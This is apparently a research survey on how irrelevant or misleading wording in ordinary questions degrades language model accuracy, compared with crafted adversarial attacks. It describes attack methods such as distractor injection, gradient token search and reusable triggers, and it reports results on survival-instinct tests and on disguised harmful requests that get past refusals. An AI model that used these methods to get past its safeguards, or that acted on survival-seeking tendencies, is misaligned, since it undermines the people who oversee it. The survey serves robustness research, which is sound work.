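# Distracting wording in ordinary questions as a source of language model errors, compared with crafted attacks

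## What distracting wording is and how it differs from an attack

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and then on examples of answered questions and followed instructions. A prompt can be a single question, but in ordinary use it often includes earlier conversation, search results, whole documents and the output of other programs. Some models, called reasoning models, are trained further to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples.

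Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. GSM8K, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, is a benchmark of several thousand grade-school maths word problems. Each takes a few steps of elementary arithmetic and has a whole-number answer, so anyone can check by hand whether a change of wording changes the answer.

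Problems like these normally contain only what the solver needs. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, objected that real situations are less tidy, and built a dataset called GSM-IC by adding one irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems. In their opening example Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now? Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. Jessica is still 24. (The sentence is also rather odd. Jessica was 4 at the time, which makes the father 12, and 14 when Claire was born. None of that touches the answer.)

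Shi and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family, which did much worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Their paper also cites psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the problem-solving accuracy of some children and even adults.

### What counts as a distractor

A distractor is text in the prompt that may change the model's answer, even though the correct answer is the same with or without it. Distractors can appear in questions outside arithmetic too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses them with moral questions, and one describes a pleasant Saturday morning with slippers, coffee and a cucumber sandwich.

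A text can be a distractor even if no model fails because of it. The sentence about Claire's father is a distractor even for a model that answers 24 every time. If the definition required a failure, every distractor ever tested would necessarily have caused one. Whether a sentence is a distractor also depends on the question. If the final question asked for the present age of Claire's father, the same sentence would be needed to reach the answer, which is 32.

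Not everything that passes the invariance test is distracting. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sort the text that may accompany a question into five kinds. They illustrate these by placing short texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and recording the change in the logit of "Berlin", the raw score the model gives that word before converting scores into probabilities.

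| Kind of text | Content of the text placed first | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | A statement that Berlin is Germany's capital | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | A false statement that Munich is Germany's capital | −2.6 |
| Related | A statement that Paris is France's capital | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | A three-word remark on the usefulness of computers | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | A remark on how efficiently computers run simulations | −2.3 |
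| Random | The single word "calculator" | −0.2 |

The golden text leaves the correct answer unchanged only because it states that answer, so the definition must also require that a distractor supply no evidence for the answer. Whether counterfactual text counts as a distractor depends on the task. If the task is to name the actual capital of Germany, the answer is still Berlin, and the sentence about Munich is a false claim that should not change the model's answer. If the task is to answer from the supplied text, the correct answer becomes Munich, and the sentence is not a distractor. Test builders would do well to keep such text in a separate category or state which task is meant. The sentence about Paris meets the definition but helps the model, presumably by showing what kind of word should come next. The two sentences about computers are clear distractors, since they have nothing to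 do with Germany and propose no rival capital but still lower the score of "Berlin".

### Where distracting text comes from

Some distractors are taken directly from real material. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a small language model, nanochat, with a distractor document added to each question. The distractor was the document that a standard keyword-ranking method ranked highest among those that did not contain the answer, which is roughly what a mediocre search would return. Compared with the question alone, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the factual questions in Natural Questions and by 1.5 points on those in SQuAD. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also drew random documents and random stretches of chat from existing datasets.

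Other distractors are written to imitate ordinary wording. Shi and colleagues filled sentence templates with names and numbers, then checked by hand that each result was acceptable English and did not change the solution. *Lost in the Noise* also used a model to write hard negatives, which are distractors that look relevant to the question. These are borderline cases because they are meant to be confusable, but they still count as ordinary wording unless someone tests them on a model and keeps the ones that cause errors.

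A third source is a deliberate search for wording that makes a model fail, which people first did by hand. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) describes writers who composed quiz questions against question-answering systems and learned to include clues that drew the system towards the wrong type of answer. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) reports a similar effort by a team of linguists and lists distractors among their most successful tricks. One of their questions echoed the wording of a passage about narrow belts, but the sizes it gave pointed to wide ones. Software can now run the search. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used one model to propose additions to maths problems and another to expose the failures. The additions they found included the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives.

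The remaining source is numerical optimisation, which was first applied to images. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$, within a size limit, that makes $L(x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible. Rajeev and colleagues trace the use of this method on text to Eric Wallace and colleagues, who in 2019 chose sequences of tokens using the gradient of such a function, which is the direction in which it rises fastest. The procedure does not require the result to read as English.

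Pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters, are widely used but fit none of these descriptions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of tokens of them in front of benchmark questions. No real document looks like that, and the researchers didn't use a model's errors to choose the text. Pseudo-words serve as a control because they have no content that might accidentally bear on the answer.

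### Three questions to ask of a test

Faced with a sentence that has made a model go wrong, a reader can tell an ordinary distractor from an attack by asking:

1. Who chose the wording, and to what end?
2. Did a model's failures guide the choice?
3. Does the test estimate an average over typical inputs, or the worst case?

The literature disagrees about how much the purpose should matter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition on which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. On their reading, the input need not be special in any way, as long as an adversary supplied it. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example without mentioning an adversary,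 as a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour. Read literally, that would cover the Jessica problem as soon as some model got it wrong. But the same document excludes inaccuracy outside adversarial use from its scope, so the literal reading is probably not intended.

Purpose is in any case hard to observe, and unlike feedback from the model, it does not affect the statistics. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure for producing inputs that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a probability distribution over inputs, however hostile the person who devised it. A defender can sample from that distribution, measure the error on it and train against it. If the procedure does depend on the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample, because retraining the model changes the wording. In this report, a crafted attack therefore means wording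 that someone has selected or optimised by testing it on a model and keeping what causes errors.

Usage of the word "distractor" varies, so its presence in a title doesn't show whether a paper is about ordinary wording or an attack. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses it for text that an adversary plants in the prompt, and reports accuracy losses of up to 60% when the text comes at the end.

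### The average and the worst case

The third question has an exact form. Let $q$ be a question, $d$ a distractor, and $q+d$ the question with the distractor added. Let $e(\cdot)$ be the chance that the model answers wrongly. For ordinary distractors the quantity of interest is the expected rise in error,

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim D}\big[\,e(q+d)-e(q)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average and $D$ is a distribution of distractors, for instance the irrelevant remarks in letters to a help desk. For an attack it is the greatest rise that any permitted text can produce,

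$$R_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\max_{d\in S}\,e(q+d)-e(q)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of texts the attacker may use. Every member of $S$ must pass the invariance test. Otherwise the maximum will simply find a text that changes the question.

The average and maximum effects of adding a sentence to a question can differ greatly. Suppose a model errs 5% of the time on a question, and there are 100 permitted sentences, all equally common. If 99 have no effect and one raises the error rate to 65%, the average increase is 0.6 percentage points and the maximum is 60. Both numbers are correct, but reporting either one as "the effect of distraction" would be misleading.

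A trigger is an intermediate case, a single fixed phrase that raises errors on many different questions. The attacker must choose $d$ once, before seeing the question, so the maximum moves outside the average over questions: $\max_{d\in S}\mathbb{E}_{q}[e(q+d)-e(q)]$. This value is at most $R_{\max}$, which uses the worst sentence for each question, and at least $R_{\text{avg}}$, provided that $D$ draws only from $S$ and does not depend on the question.

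Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, described the same contrast in training image classifiers and proposed a compromise. Their method ignores a small share $\rho$ of the permitted changes and takes the worst of the rest. With $\rho$ at 1%, the one harmful sentence in a hundred is ignored and the measured rise is zero. Whether it is sensible to ignore that sentence depends on whether someone might search for it.

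A model's average performance is also easier to measure than its worst case. Sampling estimates the average, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The worst case usually has to be approached by search, which shows only that it is at least as bad as the worst result found. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes this point about local search, and adds that a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on a given input. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences for image classifiers that later work showed to be less robust than first reported. A failed attack on a language model is likewise weak evidence of safety, because the search may have missed worse cases.

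A low $R_{\text{avg}}$ does not guarantee that a model is stable, even when no one is attacking it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes resistance to the worst permitted attack from stability, which is how little a model's outputs change when its input changes slightly. $R_{\text{avg}}$ measures neither, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. When Zhang and colleagues put pseudo-words before a set of difficult science questions, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by only 3.0 points overall. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, it fell by an average of 53.2 points after a correction for sampling noise.

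### One sentence, two roles

So nobody can tell whether a sentence is an ordinary distractor or an attack just by reading it. The remark about sleeping cats might appear in any newsletter. If it had been drawn at random from a collection of trivia, it would be an ordinary distractor, and its effect would be evidence about trivia in general. But Rajeev and colleagues found it by search, so its effect is evidence about what a search can find. Similarly, the sentence about Claire's father could become an attack if someone generated a thousand like it and published only those that produced wrong answers.

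Selection of this kind can make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. Suppose a researcher tries a thousand sentences that have no influence, each once, on a question that the model gets wrong 5% of the time. About fifty will coincide with an error by chance. If the researcher keeps only those fifty, they will seem to cause an error every time, but in a second test the model will again be wrong only about 5% of the time.

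Reliability depends on how often ordinary material leads to errors and how bad those errors are. Zhang and colleagues are thinking of agents, models that carry out long tasks through a series of actions, where one wrong answer may cause something irreversible or affect later decisions. For security, even a rare harmful phrase matters, because an attacker who has found it can use it every time. Rajeev and colleagues worry in particular about reusable triggers, which anyone can pass on.

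The two concerns still overlap. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until one of them fails. A model that is easily distracted by ordinary text is vulnerable to this attack, so a defence that blocks crafted phrases but causes more everyday errors may make the system easier to attack. How to balance the two depends on how often attackers are present. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, thinks it is unrealistic in most cases to assume that they are never present or always present. In a comparison of image classifiers that the paper reproduces, one defended model was a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers of the specified type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

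European law also sets separate duties for the two. Paragraph 4 of the AI Act's *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by third parties to alter a system's behaviour, including through inputs designed to cause a mistake. This wording places an ordinary distractor under paragraph 4 and a crafted attack under paragraph 5, although *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal difficulties and shortcomings in the provisions. The rules do not apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

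*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through the safety case for a track detector, splitting robustness into resistance to malicious attacks and tolerance of natural variation such as sensor noise. Under its method, the developer may argue that attacks are not relevant for this use, if a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain approves the argument. The detector must still cope with natural variation.

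## Collecting distracting text from real sources

The average effect of ordinary distractors depends on the distribution $D$ they come from, which the test builder has to choose. One option is to use existing text, such as awkwardly worded questions, edited articles, search results and old conversations, instead of guessing what ordinary distractors look like. But each source covers only part of what a deployed model will read, and several well-known collections lose much of the advantage of real text because they include only items that some model got wrong.

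### Questions whose own wording misleads

A question can mislead without any added sentence. Psychologists who study reading have long collected garden-path sentences, whose first words suggest a grammatical structure that turns out to be wrong. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader tends to take the deer as the thing hunted and has to reinterpret the sentence at "ran". Most editors would prevent this by adding a comma after "hunted", so such sentences are probably more common in experiments than in print.

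Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, assembled 69 sets of these sentences, 36 of them from a 2001 psychology study. Each set has a misleading version and a plain one ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"). The two versions are close to a matched pair because they differ only in word order. In 45 of the sets, the researchers also swapped the noun for a less likely target of the verb, such as a child instead of a deer. They then asked either a simple question (did the deer run into the woods?) or a hard one (did the man hunt the deer?).

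The human participants saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and could not look back. They had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. They got 95.4% of the simple questions right and 37.0% of the hard ones. The 37.0% covers both word orders, so it doesn't measure garden-path confusion alone. The choice of noun mattered more than the order. When the noun was a likely object of the verb, the difference between the two orders fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

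The answer key is also debatable. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "not necessarily", but they count "no" as right and "yes" as wrong. If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he may well be hunting that deer, so some of the "yes" answers were probably sensible guesses. Verbs like "washed" don't have this problem, because "the boy washed" means he washed himself. Word order had a clear effect with those verbs.

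The best language model, o1-preview, averaged 78%. Its prompt included the whole sentence and some worked examples, so the comparison with 37.0% reveals little about who reads better. A second task gives cleaner evidence. The researchers told models to split each sentence into two, and counted the result as correct if "deer" and "hunted" ended up in different sentences. Nearly all the models scored above 90% on the plain order, and all of them did worse on the garden-path order.

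### The car wash question

In February 2026, a different sort of misleading question spread on social media. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, since the car has to be there. The distance is a distractor, because deleting it would not change the answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post of 15 February. The poster had tried it on four chat assistants, and all four recommended walking.

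The software company Opper AI then ran the question on many more models. In its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, only five answered correctly every time over repeated trials. Opper AI also gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose to drive. That is better than 48 of the 53 models, but it doesn't suggest that the question is trivial for people.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer. Their score was

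$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is right if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, so its score would stay flat and negative. None of the seven behaved like this. Their scores fell with distance along much the same curve in both cases, and the car-wash curve was simply lower, by 2.0 to 10.1 units on average. (A shift of 2.0 multiplies the odds of "drive" by about seven.) Six of the models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving throughout, but its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away. Its correct answer is therefore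 poor evidence that it took the requirement into account.

A single question can't show how common the problem is, especially one that became famous because four assistants failed it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 142 everyday prompts, each with an unstated requirement. Fourteen models answered 84.2% of them correctly on average, but only 61.5% when, as in the car question, an object had to be at the destination. Nineteen of the scenarios had versions with the misleading cue at three strengths, and accuracy on these was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

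Even these scores are too generous to a model that always gives the cautious answer. To correct for this, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts in which changing a word or two removes the requirement. Replacing "couch" with "lamp", for instance, leaves something that a person can carry. If $p_A$ is the chance of the cautious choice when the requirement applies and $p_R$ the chance when it doesn't, selectivity is

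$$S = p_A - p_R .$$

A model that always chose to drive would have $p_A = 1$ and $S = 0$. In tests of the versions available in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had $p_A = 1.00$ and $p_R = 0.18$, so $S$ was 0.82. GPT-5.4 had $p_A = 0.92$ and $p_R = 0.31$, so $S$ was 0.61. The people who validated the prompts had an $S$ of 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their ratings were also used to select the prompts. The original weakness also remained. When an object had to be present, GPT-5.4 made the right choice in only 47% of samples.

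The same test included an ordinary distracting clause, such as a remark that the couch has a light grey cover. Its effect was close to zero for all ten models, at most 2.3 percentage points. The distance to a car wash probably misleads models because it looks like the deciding factor, unlike the colour of a couch.

The rest of the prompt also strongly affects accuracy. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a 100-metre version of the car wash question. When only a structured reasoning instruction preceded the question, the model was right in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer prompts like those used in products, the model was right in 6 of 20 trials with one and 0 of 20 with the other. The longer prompts presumably contain other instructions, so they are not pure distractors.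 Still, a result on this question means little unless the tester publishes the whole prompt.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) expanded the idea into SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 items. The two best of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, avoided the trap in 54.8% and 45.5% of items. The researchers used software to rewrite the items and kept those that a strong model failed, so the items are crafted attacks even though they sound like ordinary questions. The researchers warn that the results don't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

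### Passages changed by real edits

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its articles, and many reading-comprehension benchmarks take their passages from it. A tester can therefore replace a passage with a version that real editors produced and see whether the model still answers correctly. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, did this for nine benchmarks in four steps:

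1. Compare each revision of an article with the one before it, and keep the paragraphs that an editor modified, provided both versions exceed 500 characters.
2. Find the benchmark passages that match the older version of such a paragraph.
3. Put the newer version in their place, choosing at random if there are several.
4. Keep a passage only if it has at least one question whose listed answers all still appear in the new text.

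The questions and the answer key stay as they were.

On the two versions of SQuAD, a fairly easy benchmark, the edits lowered the overall scores of sixteen older models trained for this task by at most 1.5%. Thirteen newer language models lost more on the other seven benchmarks. Their average loss, relative to their score on the original passages, ranged from 3.9% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ to 22.2% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic.

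The DROP result calls for some caution, because the filter only checks that the words of the answer still occur in the passage. If a question asks for the sum of two figures and an editor corrects one of them, the old total may still appear in the passage but be wrong. The researchers had people check some cases, but only from SQuAD 2.0. Of 210 edited passages that had turned a correct answer into an error, 86% still supported the original answer. The other 14% did not, so those errors were the fault of the test item.

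The harmful edits usually reworded the evidence itself rather than adding something irrelevant next to it, so many were not distractors in the strict sense. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of the cases where an edit caused an error, compared with 71.5% of the cases where no model was affected. The purpose of the edit made no visible difference, since improvements to the prose caused errors and vandalism sometimes helped a model reach the right answer.

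Wu and colleagues also searched for edits that caused errors in the older models and tested newer models on them. On one of the two resulting sets, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. The search did not use GPT-4o, so this drop is good evidence that different models share weaknesses. It does not estimate the effect of an ordinary edit, because the search discarded the harmless ones.

Edit histories record how documents change over time, which few other sources do. They don't cover text without a public history, such as emails and contracts. A model may also have seen either version of an article in training.

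### Search results that are on topic but do not answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and put the results into the prompt before the model answers. These systems routinely produce distractors, because a search engine returns its best matches even when none contains the answer.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure how distracting a passage is. They give the model a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to answer from the passage or else to output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is then

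$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p),$$

the probability that the model does not abstain. The measure is cheap, since the model never has to write out an answer. For the same reason it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and a model that ignored the passage and answered correctly from memory would count as fully distracted. Amiraz and colleagues deal with this by using the score only to rank passages for the same question, on the assumption that memory affects all of them about equally.

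To make sure the passages were irrelevant, they excluded any that contained the listed answer or from which a separate model could infer it. Relevant passages can still get through when a question is ambiguous, because they may support a correct answer that the dataset doesn't list.

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. Better search brings in more relevant passages, but the irrelevant ones that remain are those that look most like answers.

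The researchers next put a distractor beside a passage that did contain the answer. With the useful passage alone, seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of questions correctly. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and adding one above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. The researchers picked those passages by how strongly a model reacted to them, so the larger loss is not an estimate for ordinary search results. Someone who wants an ordinary distractor should take the highest-ranked irrelevant passage, whatever its score.

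Amiraz and colleagues argue that a passage's distracting effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. The rank correlations between the models they tested ran from 0.47 to 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is moderate agreement, and one of their examples shows how far models can differ. The question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written by another model describes it as a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distracting effect of this passage was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B named the wrong film even when it was also given the correct passage. Passages chosen because they distract a small model may therefore distract a large one much less.

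Search engines also return pages that contradict one another. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had researchers write questions that bring up conflicting or unhelpful pages on Google. Some depend on telling two similar people or events apart, and others rest on a false premise. The pages are real, but the writers refined each question until several models repeatedly failed it. The core set, Seal-0, contains the 111 questions that five models all failed in 10 to 15 attempts each. Those five models therefore score near zero because of how the questions were selected. GPT-5, which came out later, reached 43.2% with search.

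Comparing a model with and without search on the same questions is more informative. On the broader set of 254 questions, pasting search results into the prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%. Nearly all of the drop came from questions with stable answers. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% where the answer never changes, and rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, where it changes within a year. This makes sense if the results mostly displaced facts the model had learned in training. The effect also depends on how the search is done. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 15.0% to 14.6% with pasted results, but rose to 20.5% with ChatGPT's built-in search tool.

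A further version, LongSeal, hides one useful document among 12, 20 or 30 hard negatives taken from real web pages. When the useful document came first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 negatives to 6.3% with 20 and 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. The average prompt also grew from 27,600 to 70,100 tokens, so length may explain part of the loss. Distraction is not the only difficulty, since GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of questions correctly when given just the useful document. Five researchers with unrestricted use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, compared with 28.0% for o3, the best model tested on that sample.

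### NoisyBench

Each of the collections so far tests one kind of text on one kind of task. *Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench, which puts three kinds of distractor in front of questions from eleven existing datasets. Three of the datasets test answering from documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique), and three test reasoning in logic, mathematics and science (BBEH-Mini, AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond). Three more, labelled "alignment", are multiple-choice tests of self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias. The last two, from TauBench, simulate customer service for a shop and an airline.

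Every question appears in four settings: alone, after 100 random documents, after 20 random chat histories, and after hard negatives. The chat histories are real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. For the document tasks, the hard negatives come from the original benchmarks. For the other tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a long text designed to make the problem harder without changing its answer. A model then checked that each text left the question intact and didn't give the answer away. This check removed 2.7% of the items and left 2,766 in each setting.

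The table gives each model's average over the eleven datasets.

| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
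| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every model scored lower in every setting, and hard negatives always caused the largest drops. The drops varied widely by task. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the mathematics problems. All seven models date from 2025, so current systems may show larger or smaller drops.

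The averages are harmonic means. For $n$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the harmonic mean is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i} 1/x_i}.$$

Low scores dominate the harmonic mean $H$. The ordinary average of 90 and 10 is 50, but their harmonic mean is 18. A small change in one score $x_i$ changes $H$ by $(H/x_i)^2/n$ times as much, compared with $1/n$ for the ordinary average, so a score at half of $H$ has four times the weight of a score equal to $H$. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary averages in the four settings are 80.2, 74.2, 67.3 and 57.0. By this measure, the fall with hard negatives is 29%, compared with 38% by the harmonic mean.

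The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" depends heavily on the use of a harmonic mean. It comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 0.8 on the shop task with hard negatives. That score accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean. Without the shop task, the harmonic mean falls by 51%, and the ordinary average over all eleven datasets falls by 45%. These losses are still large, but the 80% figure does not mean that the model lost four fifths of its correct answers.

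For datasets normally scored by accuracy, NoisyBench reports the chance that at least one of several answers, usually eight, is correct. A distractor that spoils half of a model's attempts may therefore barely lower the score, even though a user normally gets only one answer. The customer-service tasks instead require every attempt to succeed.

Prompt length may also explain some of the loss in accuracy, because most of the distractors run to more than 12,000 tokens and the main comparison has no neutral filler of the same length, such as pseudo-words. But the researchers held total length constant when they mixed kinds of distractor, and the mixtures did more harm than any single kind, so length can't be the whole explanation. They also found that accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question. The chats are real, but twenty unrelated conversations, probably from different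 people, don't resemble any one user's history.

When the researchers gave the models tools such as document search and a calculator, scores on clean questions improved. With any kind of distractor present, however, the models scored lower with tools than without them. Larger Qwen3 models were generally more robust, but those with 14 and 32 billion parameters barely differed. The paper also analyses the models' attention and proposes a training method.

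### Does random text make models misaligned?

In *Lost in the Noise*, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ, a social-bias test, from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. Random text lowered the scores much less, yet the paper cites these larger drops as evidence that random distractors, with no hostile intent behind them, are enough to get past a model's guardrails and make it misaligned.

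| Test | Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Social bias | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 33.7 |
| Survival instinct | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| Survival instinct | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
| Survival instinct | gpt-oss-120b | 84.7 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 67.1 |

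Even the hard-negative figures may not reflect bias. Many BBQ questions describe two people and give too little information to choose between them, so the right answer is "can't tell". An added text on the same theme can easily seem to supply the missing information, and the only check against this was another model's judgement.

The claim has better support elsewhere in the results. Random chats cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the survival-instinct test from 84.4 to 53.7, and random documents cut gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7 to 49.5. These are large effects for text that nobody wrote to mislead. It is less clear whether "misaligned" is the right word for them. The same random chats also lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the shop task from 74.8 to 40.0, a drop most naturally explained by the model losing track of its task. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish such confusion from a change in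 the model's values.

The researchers also tested guardrails directly, using harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Random documents lowered the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b from 82.3% to 75.9%, but raised that of Gemini-2.5-Pro from 38.1% to 49.0%. Random chats raised the refusal rates of three of the four models tested.

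## Adding one distracting sentence to a question

Text from real sources shows what models encounter in practice, but it makes the cause of an error hard to identify. Adding a page of search results to a question changes the prompt's length, topic and vocabulary, and any of these changes could explain a drop in accuracy. Many researchers therefore write the distracting text themselves and add only one sentence or clause to a question with a known answer. The original and altered questions form a matched pair.

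Making and using such a pair takes four steps:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, preferably one that the model can already answer.
2. Write a sentence that contributes nothing to the answer.
3. Insert it at a fixed place, then reread the whole question to confirm that the answer is still the same.
4. Give the model both versions with identical instructions and compare the results.

GSM-IC (2023), GSM-NoOp (2024) and MedDistractQA (2025) differ mainly in the second step.

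### Filling in a template

The problem about Jessica's age comes from a dataset called GSM-IC. To build it, Shi and colleagues set aside 1,000 GSM8K problems at random and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these take two steps of arithmetic, and the others take up to seven. For each problem, the researchers wrote four templates for distracting sentences on the same topic and picked four general ones on other topics. Most templates have a blank for a person and another for a number. The researchers filled the first blank with five relatives or neighbours of someone in the problem and five unconnected first names. They filled the second with four numbers of roughly the same size as those in the problem and four of a very different size.

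In one of the 100 problems, Jeanne wants to ride the Ferris wheel, which costs 5 tickets, and the roller coaster and the bumper cars, which cost 4 each. She has 5 tickets, and the question is how many more she should buy. The answer is 5 + 4 + 4 − 5 = 8.

One distracted version adds a sentence just before the final question, saying that Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. Jeanne still needs 8 more tickets. The added sentence comes from the on-topic template, with "Jeanne's neighbor" and 8 filling the blanks. A trip to the bus station has little to do with fairgrounds, so the template presumably counts as on-topic because it repeats the verb "ride". This version appears among the paper's sample prompts, but 8 is a poor choice because a model that merely copied it from the distractor would get the right answer. Keeping the correct answer out of the blanks would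 avoid this problem.

Changing one part at a time produces the other versions. Replacing the neighbour with Tom removes the link to Jeanne. Replacing 8 with 5,000 makes the number too large to count as "similar size", which means at most ten times the largest number in the problem or its solution. Using an off-topic template gives a sentence about somebody's shoe size. Eight templates, ten names and eight numbers would make 640 versions of each problem, or 64,000 in total. The dataset has 58,052, presumably because some templates lack one of the blanks.

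To save money, Shi and colleagues tested a random sample of 4,000. They mostly used chain-of-thought prompting and similar methods, asking the model to write out its steps, usually after showing it a solved example. The table gives the chain-of-thought results for two models from the GPT-3 family, counting every distracted version separately.

| Added sentence | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
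|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| All kinds together | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| On-topic | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| Off-topic | 80.7% | 72.9% |
| Person linked to the problem | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Unconnected person | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 67.2% |
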